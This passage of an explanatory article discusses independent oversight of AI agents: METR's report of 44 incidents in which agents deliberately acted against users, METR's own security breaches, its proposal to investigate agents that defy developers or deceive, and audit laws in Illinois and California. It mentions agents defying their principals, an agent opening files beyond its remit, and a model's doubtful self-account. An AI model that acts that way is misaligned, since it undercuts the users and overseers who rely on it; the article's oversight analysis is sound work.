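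According to The Decoder, METR's report lists 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so the desire to stay on good terms did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings. How that desire affected what METR left out is harder to judge. NDTV also reports that experts have questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

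Capacity is another constraint. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit of this kind. But it has six people embedded at Anthropic, which searched 481 million transcripts in a single review. They will have to depend on AI to read transcripts and on Anthropic's staff to tell them which systems hold which records.

Confidential data can also leak from any outside reader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes two security problems at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models and used it for three weeks. In the other, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished test data, and METR had accidentally loaded sensitive information about models into the same database. METR found no evidence that anyone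 had accessed sensitive information in either incident and has since separated its public software from its internal systems.

These problems give companies a fair reason to insist on security standards. They are a weaker reason to refuse access, because evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as the six METR employees at Anthropic do, and the data then stays where it is. However, the company could see what the evaluators search for.

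### Access that does not depend on an invitation

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like these. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would systematically record cases in which agents defied their developers or users. Independent researchers would lead a full investigation of the most serious cases, or at least review it in depth.

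The investigators would first establish what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were on and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, for example in a stage of training that had rewarded similar behaviour. For this they would need:

- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents had worked
- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
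- interviews with staff
- permission to run AI classifiers over the training data, to see how often similar behaviour had occurred there

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like to see the effect of training a model without particular parts of the data.

Only the first item on the list is a log, but the others matter too. In Anthropic's own investigation, researchers changed their interpretation of the Mythos 5 transcript partly because they could rerun the model with different evidence. An outside investigator who had the transcript but not the model could not have run that test, and might have been left with the model's claim that it thought the internet was a simulation.

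METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. A narrower investigation would suit the Medicare incident, where the government first needed to know which files the agent had opened. The proposal still relies on developers to record incidents honestly. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to record, so someone outside the company would also need the power to order a search.

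Legislation can provide that power. Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory independent audits, and California's AB 1405 for a registry of AI auditors. Mandatory audits mean that a company can't choose whether anyone checks it. A registry makes auditors easier to identify, and the state could remove one that did poor work, but it doesn't itself require any audits.

METR's access at Anthropic by November 2026 depended on contracts that the company could let expire. Developers that had signed no such contract did not have to give METR access. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

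For the invented benefits agency, an effective audit duty could be modest. The national audit office already receives the log's fingerprints. It could also choose 600 entry numbers at random each week and collect those entries directly from the log, so that the agency couldn't influence which cases were checked. The office's caseworkers would decide each claim again, and the office would publish the number of wrong refusals without needing the agency's permission. At six minutes an entry, this would take two more full-time readers. The office would also need the power to demand documents outside the log, such as the minutes of the January meeting at which managers lowered the limit.
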